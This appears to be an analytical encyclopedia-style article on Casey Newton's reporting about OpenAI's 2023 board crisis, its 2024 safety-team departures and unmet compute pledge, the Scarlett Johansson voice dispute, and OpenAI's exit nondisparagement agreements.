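# Casey Newton on OpenAI's 2024 safety departures and nondisparagement agreements

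## Newton's view of OpenAI before May 2024

Casey Newton is an American technology journalist and the founder of the newsletter Platformer. In May 2024 the two leaders of the OpenAI team responsible for controlling very advanced AI resigned, and the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had tied departing employees' equity to a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Newton treated both events as evidence on whether the public could trust OpenAI with the technology it was building. He already had a view on that question. Six months earlier, OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. During the crisis Newton wrote a long column that faulted the board's conduct but defended its reasons for worrying.

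Newton was for years the Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, where he covered content moderation and the labour practices of large technology companies. He founded Platformer in October 2020, and his biography page, *Casey Newton*, puts its readership at more than 200,000 a week. Platformer's *Ethics policy* discloses that he still holds stock options in Vox Media, which owns both The Verge and Vox. In October 2022 he and Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, launched the weekly Times podcast Hard Fork. Roose recalls in *Leaving The Times* that they originally pitched a show about cryptocurrency and other fashions of 2021. ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the launch, and AI soon became the show's main subject. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) writes that the hosts regularly interviewed AI executives and asked them from the beginning how they planned to build their systems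 safely. Hard Fork ended in September 2026. The same month NPR (2026) announced its successor, Machine Gods, a twice-weekly show about AI with the same hosts, which began in October.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can, benefits all of humanity. The research cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the founders created a for-profit company under the nonprofit and took money from investors. The nonprofit's board kept control of both organizations and had a duty to the mission. Its independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) repeated in the statement announcing Altman's firing. In principle, the people with the final say therefore had no financial reason to prefer growth to caution.

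Six people sat on that board in the autumn of 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

### The superalignment team and its two promises

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI also announced a research team to address the dangers its board was supposed to watch for. The Superalignment team was led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The usual method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, so it fails once people can no longer understand the answers they are judging. OpenAI admitted that it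 had no method for aligning systems much smarter than humans.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on a lot of computing power, and have it work out how to align its more capable successors. To check whether they could trust it, the researchers would use other AI models to help people evaluate its work and would search automatically for signs of bad behaviour. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests would detect them.

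One of the two promises that came with the plan was a deadline. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. Leike explained the choice a few weeks later in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He said four years was ambitious but seemed achievable, and that a result by mid-2027 would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. He wanted to know within two years which techniques would work, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three. If the team missed the goal, he said, it would have to tell the public.

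The other promise was computing power. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Leike's strategy depended heavily on this compute, because he planned to turn computing power into alignment research. The announcement was ambiguous about who would get it. One sentence assigns the 20 percent to the new team's effort, while another spreads it over four years and assigns it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, on which OpenAI expected many teams to work. A source told Fortune (2024) that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the pledge as "a real and meaningful commitment", though he remained deeply sceptical that the plan made the hard parts of the problem any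 easier.

Leike told Filan he feared a scenario in which a system was probably safe, but a few experts were still worried and every week of delay cost the company something like a billion dollars. He wanted better measurements so that nobody would have to argue from hunches. He added that his team was badly placed to audit OpenAI's systems because it was not independent of the company. Within OpenAI, the board had the power to overrule management.

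### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board used that power to dismiss Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but giving no details. Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned as president in solidarity. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company for two days before the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, announced a new research division for Altman and Brockman to lead. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the two men returned. Sutskever, who by some accounts had led the move against Altman, had also apologised by then for his part in it. On Tuesday night Altman was chief executive again, and Shear wrote on X that he was "deeply pleased"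 after about 72 very intense hours of work, Fortune (2023) reported.

Newton published *OpenAI's alignment problem* in Platformer on the Monday after the board fired Altman, when he was still out and the company looked close to collapse. Newton had interviewed him for Hard Fork the Wednesday before.

### The case Newton made for a board he thought had failed

He began with a question he had asked Toner on stage less than two months earlier at the Code Conference, a technology industry event. OpenAI's charter gave her, as a director, the power to halt the company's work on AGI, and he asked whether she would really do so and move the staff to other projects. Toner demurred. Newton blamed his own clumsy wording, which had suggested she might shut down the entire company. She declined to comment when he emailed her after the firing. Even so, the exchange shows that, before the crisis, Newton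 was already asking whether a director would ever use the board's emergency power.

Newton then tried and failed to establish why the board had fired Altman. The directors had complained of a lack of candour. Sutskever told staff that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefited everyone, which some employees took as a hint that Altman was moving too fast. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, then ruled out malfeasance and anything to do with finance, business, safety, security or privacy, and attributed the firing to a breakdown in communication. Shear also ruled out a safety dispute. Newton thought these statements "all but" exonerated Altman, who had built a research nonprofit into a company worth as much as $90 billion and now seemed to have lost his job over an unspecified misunderstanding.

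Newton argued that the directors made Altman "the protagonist and hero of this story" by refusing to explain themselves. Altman posted on X in step with his many allies at the company, and came to look like a deposed elected leader about to sweep back into office. Newton was explaining why the public sympathized with Altman, and the rest of the column gives reasons to doubt that he had earned that sympathy.

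Most of the coverage that weekend focused on the value the board had destroyed. Newton found this understandable but irrelevant to nearly everyone. He thought it would matter more to most people which jobs OpenAI's products eliminated or created, what the technology could do, and which features the company disabled before release. Someone had to weigh those things against commercial success, and OpenAI had given its nonprofit board that responsibility.

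Newton defended that arrangement by explaining why the founders chose it. They had judged a government project unfeasible and rejected a venture-backed startup because they did not want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence. That left a nonprofit. OpenAI "was never meant to compete on speed," Newton wrote, and he argued that a nonprofit has different incentives from an ordinary company. If a researcher asks whether a new model could help someone design a bioweapon, or could plan and carry out schemes for cybercriminals, the question means another layer of review and a later launch at an ordinary company, but at a nonprofit it can seem like the only kind of question worth asking.

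Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each philanthropic dollar. Its reputation had collapsed a year earlier along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. But Newton pointed out that effective altruists had funded research into the long-term dangers of AI well before large language models were widely available, and that they had been right about how fast the technology would improve, as anyone who had used both GPT-3 and GPT-4 could see. He acknowledged that progress might stall before a GPT-5. He took a similar view of the people sounding the alarm three years later, when he and Roose wrote in *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026) that those who issue such warnings "have been right about a lot of things for a long time".

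He also gathered evidence, nearly all of it from other newsrooms, that OpenAI had drifted from its purpose. The Atlantic had reported that OpenAI released ChatGPT more because it feared its rival Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot than because it was confident ChatGPT would benefit society. (Newton's fiancé has worked at Anthropic since January 2025, more than a year after the column.) At its developer conference that November, OpenAI had introduced custom chatbots, and their release had reportedly infuriated Sutskever. Newton saw them as a first step towards agents, a top concern of safety researchers. Altman was also launching the eyeball-scanning cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, raising a venture fund, and seeking billions for a company that would make AI chips.

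Newton conceded that Steve Jobs and Jack Dorsey had each run two companies at once, but argued that neither had led an organisation with a public mission like OpenAI's, and that a chip business could speed up the development OpenAI existed to handle cautiously. He called the conflict obvious, even without asking what Altman had told the board about these ventures, and when. That passing remark about the board comes close to the explanation Toner gave in a May 2024 interview. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter.

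The obvious weakness in Newton's defence of the board is that the directors had cited none of these grounds themselves. He could not know whether the chip company or the chatbots had influenced any director's vote, and he did not claim to. He argued that a board with OpenAI's mandate had plenty to worry about, whatever its actual concerns were that Friday.

Newton harshly criticized the board's competence, writing that the directors had "overplayed" their hand. In his view, ChatGPT's success had turned the nonprofit into an afterthought for the company's 700-plus employees, and Altman was popular inside and outside the company. A former employee described OpenAI to Newton as "a money incinerator". He found it extremely difficult to imagine how the company could now raise the money it needed, and he questioned whether it would have any staff left. He wrote that the directors might yet prove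 to have been good stewards of the mission, but that they had failed entirely as stewards of the institution.

Newton blamed the board's silence for making Altman a hero, but he also thought the board would have lost to Altman even if it had communicated well. These views are in some tension. If he was right about the second, the silence damaged the directors' reputations and perhaps the public's understanding of the dispute, but it did not decide the outcome. Newton's fear of an exodus lasted about a day, because Altman's return kept the staff from leaving.

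Newton saw some truth in the lesson many people were drawing, that nonprofit governance and commercial incentives cannot mix, but he resisted it. He could imagine an Altman who was content with one job, managed his board's concerns and still built OpenAI into a giant. This view puts much of the blame on Altman's divided attention and suggests that the structure might have held under someone else. That is plausible but impossible to test. Newton also passed quickly over a problem he had described himself, that a company in constant need of investors' money will feel pressure to move fast however many jobs its chief executive holds.

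Newton concluded that the board "got almost everything wrong" but was "right to worry about the terms on which we build the future". The weekend had made safety advocates look like laughingstocks, and he suspected it would be a long time before anyone else in the industry tried anything but "the path of least resistance". He set no date and named no test, so the forecast is hard to score, but its logic is clear enough. Other founders had just watched a board act on its mandate and nearly lose the company, and would not be eager to give their own boards the same power.

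In November 2023, Newton placed his limited hopes for restraint at OpenAI in the directors. He did not mention the Superalignment team in the column.

### What Shear denied

Newton's argument in May 2024 would depend on one statement from that weekend. In a postscript to the long message introducing himself as interim chief executive, Shear (2023) wrote, "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He said the board's reasoning was completely different, without saying what it was, and that he had checked it before accepting the job. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

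Shear denied only a "specific" disagreement over safety, such as a quarrel over a particular model or launch. The board could still have lost confidence in how Altman handled safety generally. Shear was also relaying what the directors had told him, at one in the morning on his first day. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that he soon threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* contrasted his account with a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed source described disagreements between Altman and the board over safety, commercialisation and the speed of development.

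Shear's version later gained official support. After Altman's return, a reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and the firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the new chair, Bret Taylor, told reporters that the old board's concerns were about "a breakdown in trust", as OODA Loop (2024) quoted him, and not about product safety or security, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to customers and partners. The review found that the former directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

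Taylor was speaking for a board that had just declared its full confidence in Altman, and OpenAI released only a summary of the findings. Still, Lightcap, Shear and Taylor all said that a safety dispute had not caused Altman's firing, and no former director had yet publicly given a detailed account that contradicted them. But a breakdown in trust also bears on safety, because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot easily judge whether the company is being careful.

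Altman rejoined the board that March. Sutskever and Leike's team still had more than three years left to meet its deadline.

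## The May 2024 departures and Newton's case against OpenAI

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. On Monday 13 May 2024, shortly before Google's annual developer conference, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could handle text, audio and video in real time. The demo used a warm, rather flirtatious female voice called Sky. Many viewers thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, and Altman marked the demo by posting the film's title on X.

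On Tuesday Sutskever announced he was leaving. He had stayed away from work since the attempt to remove Altman, but his farewell did not suggest a quarrel. Fortune (2024) quoted him calling the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and saying he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI. He also endorsed Altman, Brockman, Murati and his own successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Leike resigned at almost the same time and did not at first say why.

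He explained his resignation in a thread on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He thought the company should put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society. For the past few months, he wrote, his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that over the past years safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by telling the remaining staff that he was counting on them to change the culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

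Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company reassigned the roughly 25 people still on it. According to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log on the forum LessWrong, another co-founder, John Schulman, at first seemed set to take over the alignment work. He had also left by late August. Fortune (2024) listed him with several others who had left, including Collin Burns, the lead author of the team's main published paper.

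Altman first answered Leike on Friday with a short, conciliatory post. "He's right we have a lot more to do," he wrote, as quoted in Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*. On Saturday, he and Brockman published a longer statement. They said safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model, and that they did not yet know when future models would meet their safety bar. If that delayed releases, they wrote, "it's ok". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) interpreted that line as a response to the charge of rushing. They also wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that empirical understanding could help show how to proceed, according to the copy posted as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*.

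The LessWrong log dismissed the statement as empty. That is a little unfair, because the two men were describing a different approach to safety from Leike's. Leike wanted to work out how to control much smarter systems before anyone built them, while they emphasized testing the models the company was currently developing. But they did not respond to his complaint about computing power.

### The fate of the 20 percent

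Fortune's AI editor checked Leike's complaint within days. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that it never got close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request extra capacity, known inside OpenAI as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and other executives took part in the decisions.

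In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising a system smarter than themselves. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

All of these sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their equity. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. The pledge was also vague enough that the company could have argued that most of the computing power was still to come, or that other teams' work counted towards the total. The first defence became hard to sustain once OpenAI had dissolved the team. Later reporting supported the sources. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation found that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware, which is at best a tenth of the pledge.

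Kahn's article appeared on the morning of 21 May. Newton had published his verdict the day before, without this evidence, which would have been its strongest support.

### The column of 20 May

A statement from Johansson on Monday 20 May prompted Newton to write *OpenAI loses its voice*, which Platformer published the same day. Johansson said that Altman had asked her the previous September to lend her voice to ChatGPT, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the GPT-4o demo. She said she was "shocked, angered and in disbelief" at how much Sky sounded like her. OpenAI had withdrawn the voice the night before, after two letters from her lawyers. Sherwood News republished the column as *OpenAI vs. the world*, under a headline on how worried people should be about OpenAI's leadership.

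Newton began by claiming that OpenAI "hasn't been the same company" since Altman's return. He acknowledged that fast-growing startups often go through upheaval. But OpenAI's founders had set it up as a nonprofit lab to develop superhuman intelligence safely, so he would not excuse it as an ordinary startup.

Newton traced the change to Altman's firing. He argued that many people had wrongly assumed the board removed Altman over safety, and that safety work lost standing as a result. It "perhaps should not be surprising", he wrote, that the company gave the work lower priority once Altman was back, and he cited the dissolved team as evidence. He saw the same attitude in the voice dispute. He believed OpenAI had gone ahead with a "voice clone" of Johansson against her explicit wishes because it was determined to upstage Google. After years of telling the public that commercial success was secondary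 to a nobler ambition, he wrote, the company was now telling "a story about winning at all costs".

Newton also thought nothing was restraining OpenAI, which had so far faced only angry posts on social media. Microsoft had that day announced a range of PCs built around OpenAI's technology, and a partnership with Apple was expected within weeks. According to one analysis, the ChatGPT app's revenue had risen 22 percent on the day of the demo.

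The old board had accused Altman of not being "consistently candid". In the column's boldest suggestion, made in a parenthesis, Newton wrote that the charge "seems worth revisiting" in light of what Johansson had described. In November, he had thought that the company's own statements all but cleared Altman.

Very little of this was Newton's own reporting. NPR had published Johansson's statement, Vox had revealed the exit agreements, The Verge had interviewed an OpenAI manager about the voice, and Leike had posted his criticisms publicly. Newton added his impression of the demo, which he found technically dazzling, though its flirting unsettled him. He also recalled that Altman had once told him OpenAI would not pursue AI tools that doubled as romantic companions. He asked the company for comment and got no reply. In the column, Newton interprets facts that others had made public, and its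 value depends on whether those facts fit together as he said.

Newton was slightly wrong to write that Leike "quit on Friday", which was the day Leike gave his reasons. Kahn made the same mistake. The AI critic Gary Marcus had already listed Leike as having left in a post of 15 May, which Fortune's article on Sutskever's exit reproduced, and the LessWrong log recorded both resignations before its first update of 17 May. The error does not affect Newton's argument, but it obscures the fact that the team lost both its leaders at almost the same time.

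### A turn in November, or a longer slide

Newton's case depends on Altman's return having marked a real change, but Leike's statement, his main evidence, supports this less than the column implies. Leike had said that safety gave way to products "over the past years", and Newton quoted only the end of the sentence, omitting that phrase. If the decline took years, it began well before November 2023, and Altman's return cannot have caused it.

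But Leike said in his thread that the culture had been slipping for years, while the struggle for computing power had taken place over the "past few months", roughly the period Newton had in mind. Five of Kahn's sources agreed that access got worse after the fight over Altman, but one said the team had been short of chips from the start. Newton would have done better to quote the line about the past few months. He did soften his opening claim further down, where he wrote that OpenAI had looked unlike a research nonprofit ever since it released ChatGPT, and "much more so" since Altman came back. That weaker claim, of a long decline that sped up, fits Leike's account well. It also fits Newton's own column of November 2023, which described the company as drifting from its purpose during Altman's first run as chief executive.

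Newton's explanation for the steeper part is less secure. It requires people inside OpenAI to have turned against safety work because they blamed it for the firing. That is possible, and Newton had good reason to call the blame mistaken, since Shear and Taylor had both denied that a safety dispute lay behind the decision. But he offered no evidence that the mistake influenced anyone who controlled the company's chips. Kahn's sources gave a simpler account. Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, had voted to fire the chief executive. They said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it, contrary to some reports that he was still helping to lead it remotely. A team in that position could easily lose its computing budget even if everyone at OpenAI knew why the board had acted.

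Commenters under the LessWrong log argued over a more basic objection, that OpenAI may never have had a real commitment to safety to lose. One thought the Superalignment pledge had always been a public relations exercise and that OpenAI would only ever do alignment work that did not slow it down. Another answered that a company interested only in appearances would have spent its money on marketing and lobbying instead of publishing specialised research that few policymakers would read. On this view, OpenAI contained rival factions, and the one that cared most about safety lost power in the struggle over Altman. Newton's column makes sense only if something like the second view is right. The team's published research and the testimony that access got worse both support that view. However, OpenAI delivered a tenth or less of what it promised, which suggests that it may never have taken the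 number seriously.

Newton also left out some evidence in OpenAI's favor. He called Sutskever's farewell "anodyne" and reported only its mention of a personal project, not its prediction that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Sutskever had led the team, so his endorsement deserved a sentence, even if the exit agreements gave readers a reason to discount it. Newton was also too hard on the company's reply to Leike, which he said did not address the criticism directly. That is a fair description of the long statement, but Altman's first post conceded part of Leike's point.

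OpenAI's leaders had their own argument about speed. As Axios summarised it, they had come to believe that the best way to make the future safe was to get the technology to many people quickly, so that the public could get used to it and expose its flaws. A popular product would then be part of the safety plan. Newton did not address this argument. It does not explain why the company would refuse chips to the people studying the long-term problem, since releasing today's chatbot reveals little about how to supervise a system smarter than its users. But it does make the eagerness to ship, on which Newton based much of his case, weak evidence of indifference to safety, much weaker than the unmet promise.

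### What remained of the voice dispute

The column relied most heavily on the Johansson affair, the part that later reporting weakened. Newton wrote that Altman asked to license her voice, she refused, and OpenAI used the closest match it could find anyway.

Within days, The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* reported that OpenAI had hired the actress behind Sky months before Altman contacted Johansson. The casting flier was for nonunion actors with warm, engaging voices who sounded between 25 and 45. The actress's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to her client. Reporters who listened to the actress's first voice test found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky's. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, told the paper that Murati alone had made the decisions about voices, and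 that Altman was on a world tour for much of the casting.

OpenAI's own timeline, in *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), matches this account. The casting call went out on 10 May 2023, and the actors recorded their parts in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September, about becoming a sixth voice alongside the existing five. She declined a week later, and OpenAI launched the five on 25 September. So OpenAI cannot have created Sky as a substitute after she declined. Newton's phrase about Altman "negotiating with her for the better part of a year" also looks overstated, because the timeline lists only two approaches, eight months apart.

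OpenAI wrote that timeline and supplied the documents the Post examined, which is a reason for some caution. But the Post also interviewed the agent and people involved in the casting, and it heard the recordings. Newton mentioned OpenAI's published account of the casting in his column but gave it little weight against Johansson's statement. He should have given it more weight on the question of where the voice came from.

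Sky did sound like Johansson. At NPR's request, a speech laboratory at Arizona State University used several AI models to compare Sky with about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than those of 98 percent of the others, though she was not always the best match, according to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). By that figure, perhaps a dozen actresses sounded more like Sky than she did. This is about what one would expect if OpenAI had happened to hire someone with a similar voice, but it does not rule out that somebody at the company liked the similarity.

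Newton's complaint still holds where it concerns Altman's conduct. Altman approached Johansson a second time just before the launch, did not wait for an answer, and then invited the comparison with his post on X. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told The Washington Post that all of this counted against OpenAI. If the company never meant Sky to sound like Johansson, he asked, why contact her two days before the demo? The head of the recording industry's trade association thought Johansson might have a strong case and compared it to Bette Midler's successful 1980s suit against Ford, which had hired an impersonator of the singer for its advertisements. The comparison is imperfect, since Ford hired its singer after Midler had refused. But it shows that a company can wrong a performer without copying a recording, so part of Newton's objection holds even though Sky was not a clone.

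His remark about candour also has better support than the evidence he used. OpenAI's first account of the voices, published on 19 May, explained how the company found its actors but did not mention that Altman, its chief executive, had tried to recruit Johansson, whom many people thought the Sky voice resembled. It added this on 22 May, after Johansson had spoken publicly. Altman apologised to her on 20 May for not having communicated better.

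Even so, the old board had accused Altman of not being candid with its directors. The omission from a company blog post about an actress is evidence of how OpenAI treated the public. It gives some reason to ask whether the directors were treated the same way, but it doesn't establish what Altman told them.

The reporting also complicates Newton's idea that a single habit came back with Altman. Allyn (2024) reported for NPR that OpenAI said Altman had left the casting to Murati, who told NPR she did not know what Johansson sounded like until people began comparing Johansson's voice with Sky. Murati was also one of the executives involved in refusing the safety team its chips. If OpenAI had a habit of putting products first, it was not Altman's alone, and replacing him might not have ended it.

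### A new committee and a withdrawn preview

On 28 May OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical decisions across all its projects. Altman would lead it with fellow directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Quartz reported that the committee had 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards, after which it would make recommendations to the full board and OpenAI would publish an update on those it adopted. The company also confirmed that it had begun training the successor to GPT-4.

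The obvious objection was that OpenAI would be reviewing itself. Altman would sit on both the committee and the board that received its advice. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, pointed out that he was taking charge of safety only weeks after dismantling the team responsible for it. IT Brew (2024), in *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*, doubted that insiders would satisfy the critics. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, reported that Altman left the committee that September. His departure dealt with the most glaring conflict of interest, but it came after the 90-day review had ended.

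Newton and Roose reviewed recent developments in AI safety in Hard Fork's *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), released on 31 May, three days after OpenAI announced the committee. The segment came about because OpenAI had given Newton early access to its new voice assistant and then withdrawn it for safety reasons. This was a modest point in the company's favour, because less than two weeks after Altman and Brockman had said they would accept delays for the sake of safety, OpenAI was holding back the product with which it had upstaged Google.

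## The exit agreements and the question of who could speak

Hardly anyone who left OpenAI that spring would say why. Leike's first public message was simply "I resigned". On Friday 17 May, the day he gave his reasons, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported one cause of the silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). She wrote that the company's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising it for the rest of their lives, and from even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

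The exit papers combined a nondisclosure agreement, which protects confidential information, with a nondisparagement agreement, which bars criticism even when it is true and rests on public facts. Piper acknowledged that nondisclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but she found the threat to take back vested equity unusual. Startups pay people largely in equity, which can be worth far more than their salaries, and employees think of vested equity as pay they have already received. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told her that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

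### A threat OpenAI said it never carried out

After the story appeared, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On Saturday Altman admitted on X that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

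Piper's second story, which Vox published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees. A holding company handled employees' equity, and under its incorporation documents, departing employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A letter in the exit papers repeated the condition. A contract normally requires each side to give something, but in return for an employee's silence, OpenAI offered only permission to keep equity the employee had already earned.

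Most people gave in to the pressure to sign the exit papers. In two cases Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One employee asked for another week, and OpenAI insisted on the deadline in an email. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

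One former employee refused and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales at which a private company's staff can cash in their shares. He would have kept his stake but been unable to sell it. OpenAI could have done this and still truthfully said it had never clawed back anyone's equity.

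Piper did not report any completed cancellations, and the company's denial may well be accurate. But it is a weak defence, because if most people sign for fear of losing millions, the company never needs to take the money.

Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to judge. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Lightcap had signed the agreement restricting what a former employee could say. Altman had signed the holding company's documents on 10 April 2023, and Gizmodo concluded that the leak suggested he had known. His signature proves only that he had the chance to know, since chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers have drafted. But the power to take equity back appeared in several passages of those documents, and Piper found it hard to see how the executives could have signed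 them, and the letters, without noticing.

Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. By his account, OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks when Piper's first story appeared, but it apologized publicly only afterwards.

OpenAI then went well beyond Altman's apology. It promised to remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It also wrote to former staff that their equity was safe whether or not they had signed. Piper called this a huge step forward, but she wanted a commitment that nobody would lose the right to sell shares for refusing to sign or for criticising OpenAI. The company had said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and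 that it did not expect this to change. Its promise covered criticism but did not release anyone from the duty to protect confidential information, a limit that became important two weeks later.

### Newton's explanation for Sutskever's farewell

Piper made the discovery, and Newton credited Vox for it in his column of 20 May. He then offered the exit agreements as an explanation for why Sutskever had not said more about the circumstances of his departure.

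Newton described the exit agreements a little too strongly. According to Platformer, the agreement "forces" departing employees "to give up all vested equity" if they refuse to sign, whereas Piper had written that they could lose it. Newton reported Altman's apology but not the company's statement that it had never cancelled anyone's equity. He also called the whole package a nondisclosure agreement, which blurred the difference between keeping information secret and not voicing an opinion.

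His explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that Sutskever signed anything. A ban on criticism might explain why he left criticism out, but it would not have required him to predict that OpenAI would build safe AGI, as he did. Sutskever also had other reasons for tact, having publicly regretted his part in firing Altman. The agreements made criticism financially risky, but some people were evidently willing to take the risk. Leike publicly accused the company of neglecting safety before Altman had apologised for the threat to equity.

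Newton and Roose discussed the two departures on 24 May in *ScarJo vs. ChatGPT + Neuralink's First Patient Opens Up*, an episode of The New York Times' Hard Fork. The episode notes list Piper's story about the leaked documents as further reading. A week later, Newton addressed a silence that had bothered him since November.

### "Why the heck" Toner had waited

In the last week of May, Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist about why OpenAI's governance had failed, and Toner gave a podcast interview. Newton and his co-host went through her charges in their 31 May episode, The New York Times' *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check*. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch only afterward and had not known that Altman owned the OpenAI startup fund. She also said that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's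 safety processes on several occasions, and that the four who voted to fire him had concluded they could not believe what he told them.

Newton thought the ChatGPT story especially revealing. An ordinary startup's board, he said, would have been delighted that its "little rascal" of a chief executive had released a hugely successful product while nobody was watching. But OpenAI's founders had set it up to manage such releases carefully. He inferred that Altman saw himself as working only for a company "whose only job is to push the frontier forward", not for a nonprofit.

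Toner's account also complicates Newton's claim, in his 20 May column, that people had wrongly identified safety as the reason for the firing. She did not describe a quarrel over one model or launch, so her account is consistent with Shear's denial. But if Altman misinformed the directors about safety processes, then safety was one of the things they could no longer trust him on. Newton did not revisit the point, and in June he still wrote that the board had acted for reasons related to governance. That is true but omits the most relevant detail, which is what Toner said about the safety processes.

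Newton wanted Toner to talk and was exasperated only that she had taken so long. "Why the heck could Helen Toner not have told us this in November?" he asked. He doubted that an earlier explanation would have kept Altman out, but he thought it would have spared the AI safety movement six months of ridicule, during which its members looked like "a bunch of nerds" frightened of a ghost in the machine. When Roose read out a statement from Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, expressing disappointment that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", Newton called it insane.

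Newton recognised that the directors had feared retaliation or a lawsuit, but he dismissed the fear because "in this country, you have an absolute right to say the truth". That is legally wrong. Truth is a defence against defamation, but it does not protect someone who has promised to keep quiet, or a director who has a duty to keep the board's business confidential. Even a defendant who wins has to pay for lawyers. Newton had reason to know he was wrong, because eleven days earlier he had described contracts that punished former employees for criticising OpenAI, with no exception for true criticism.

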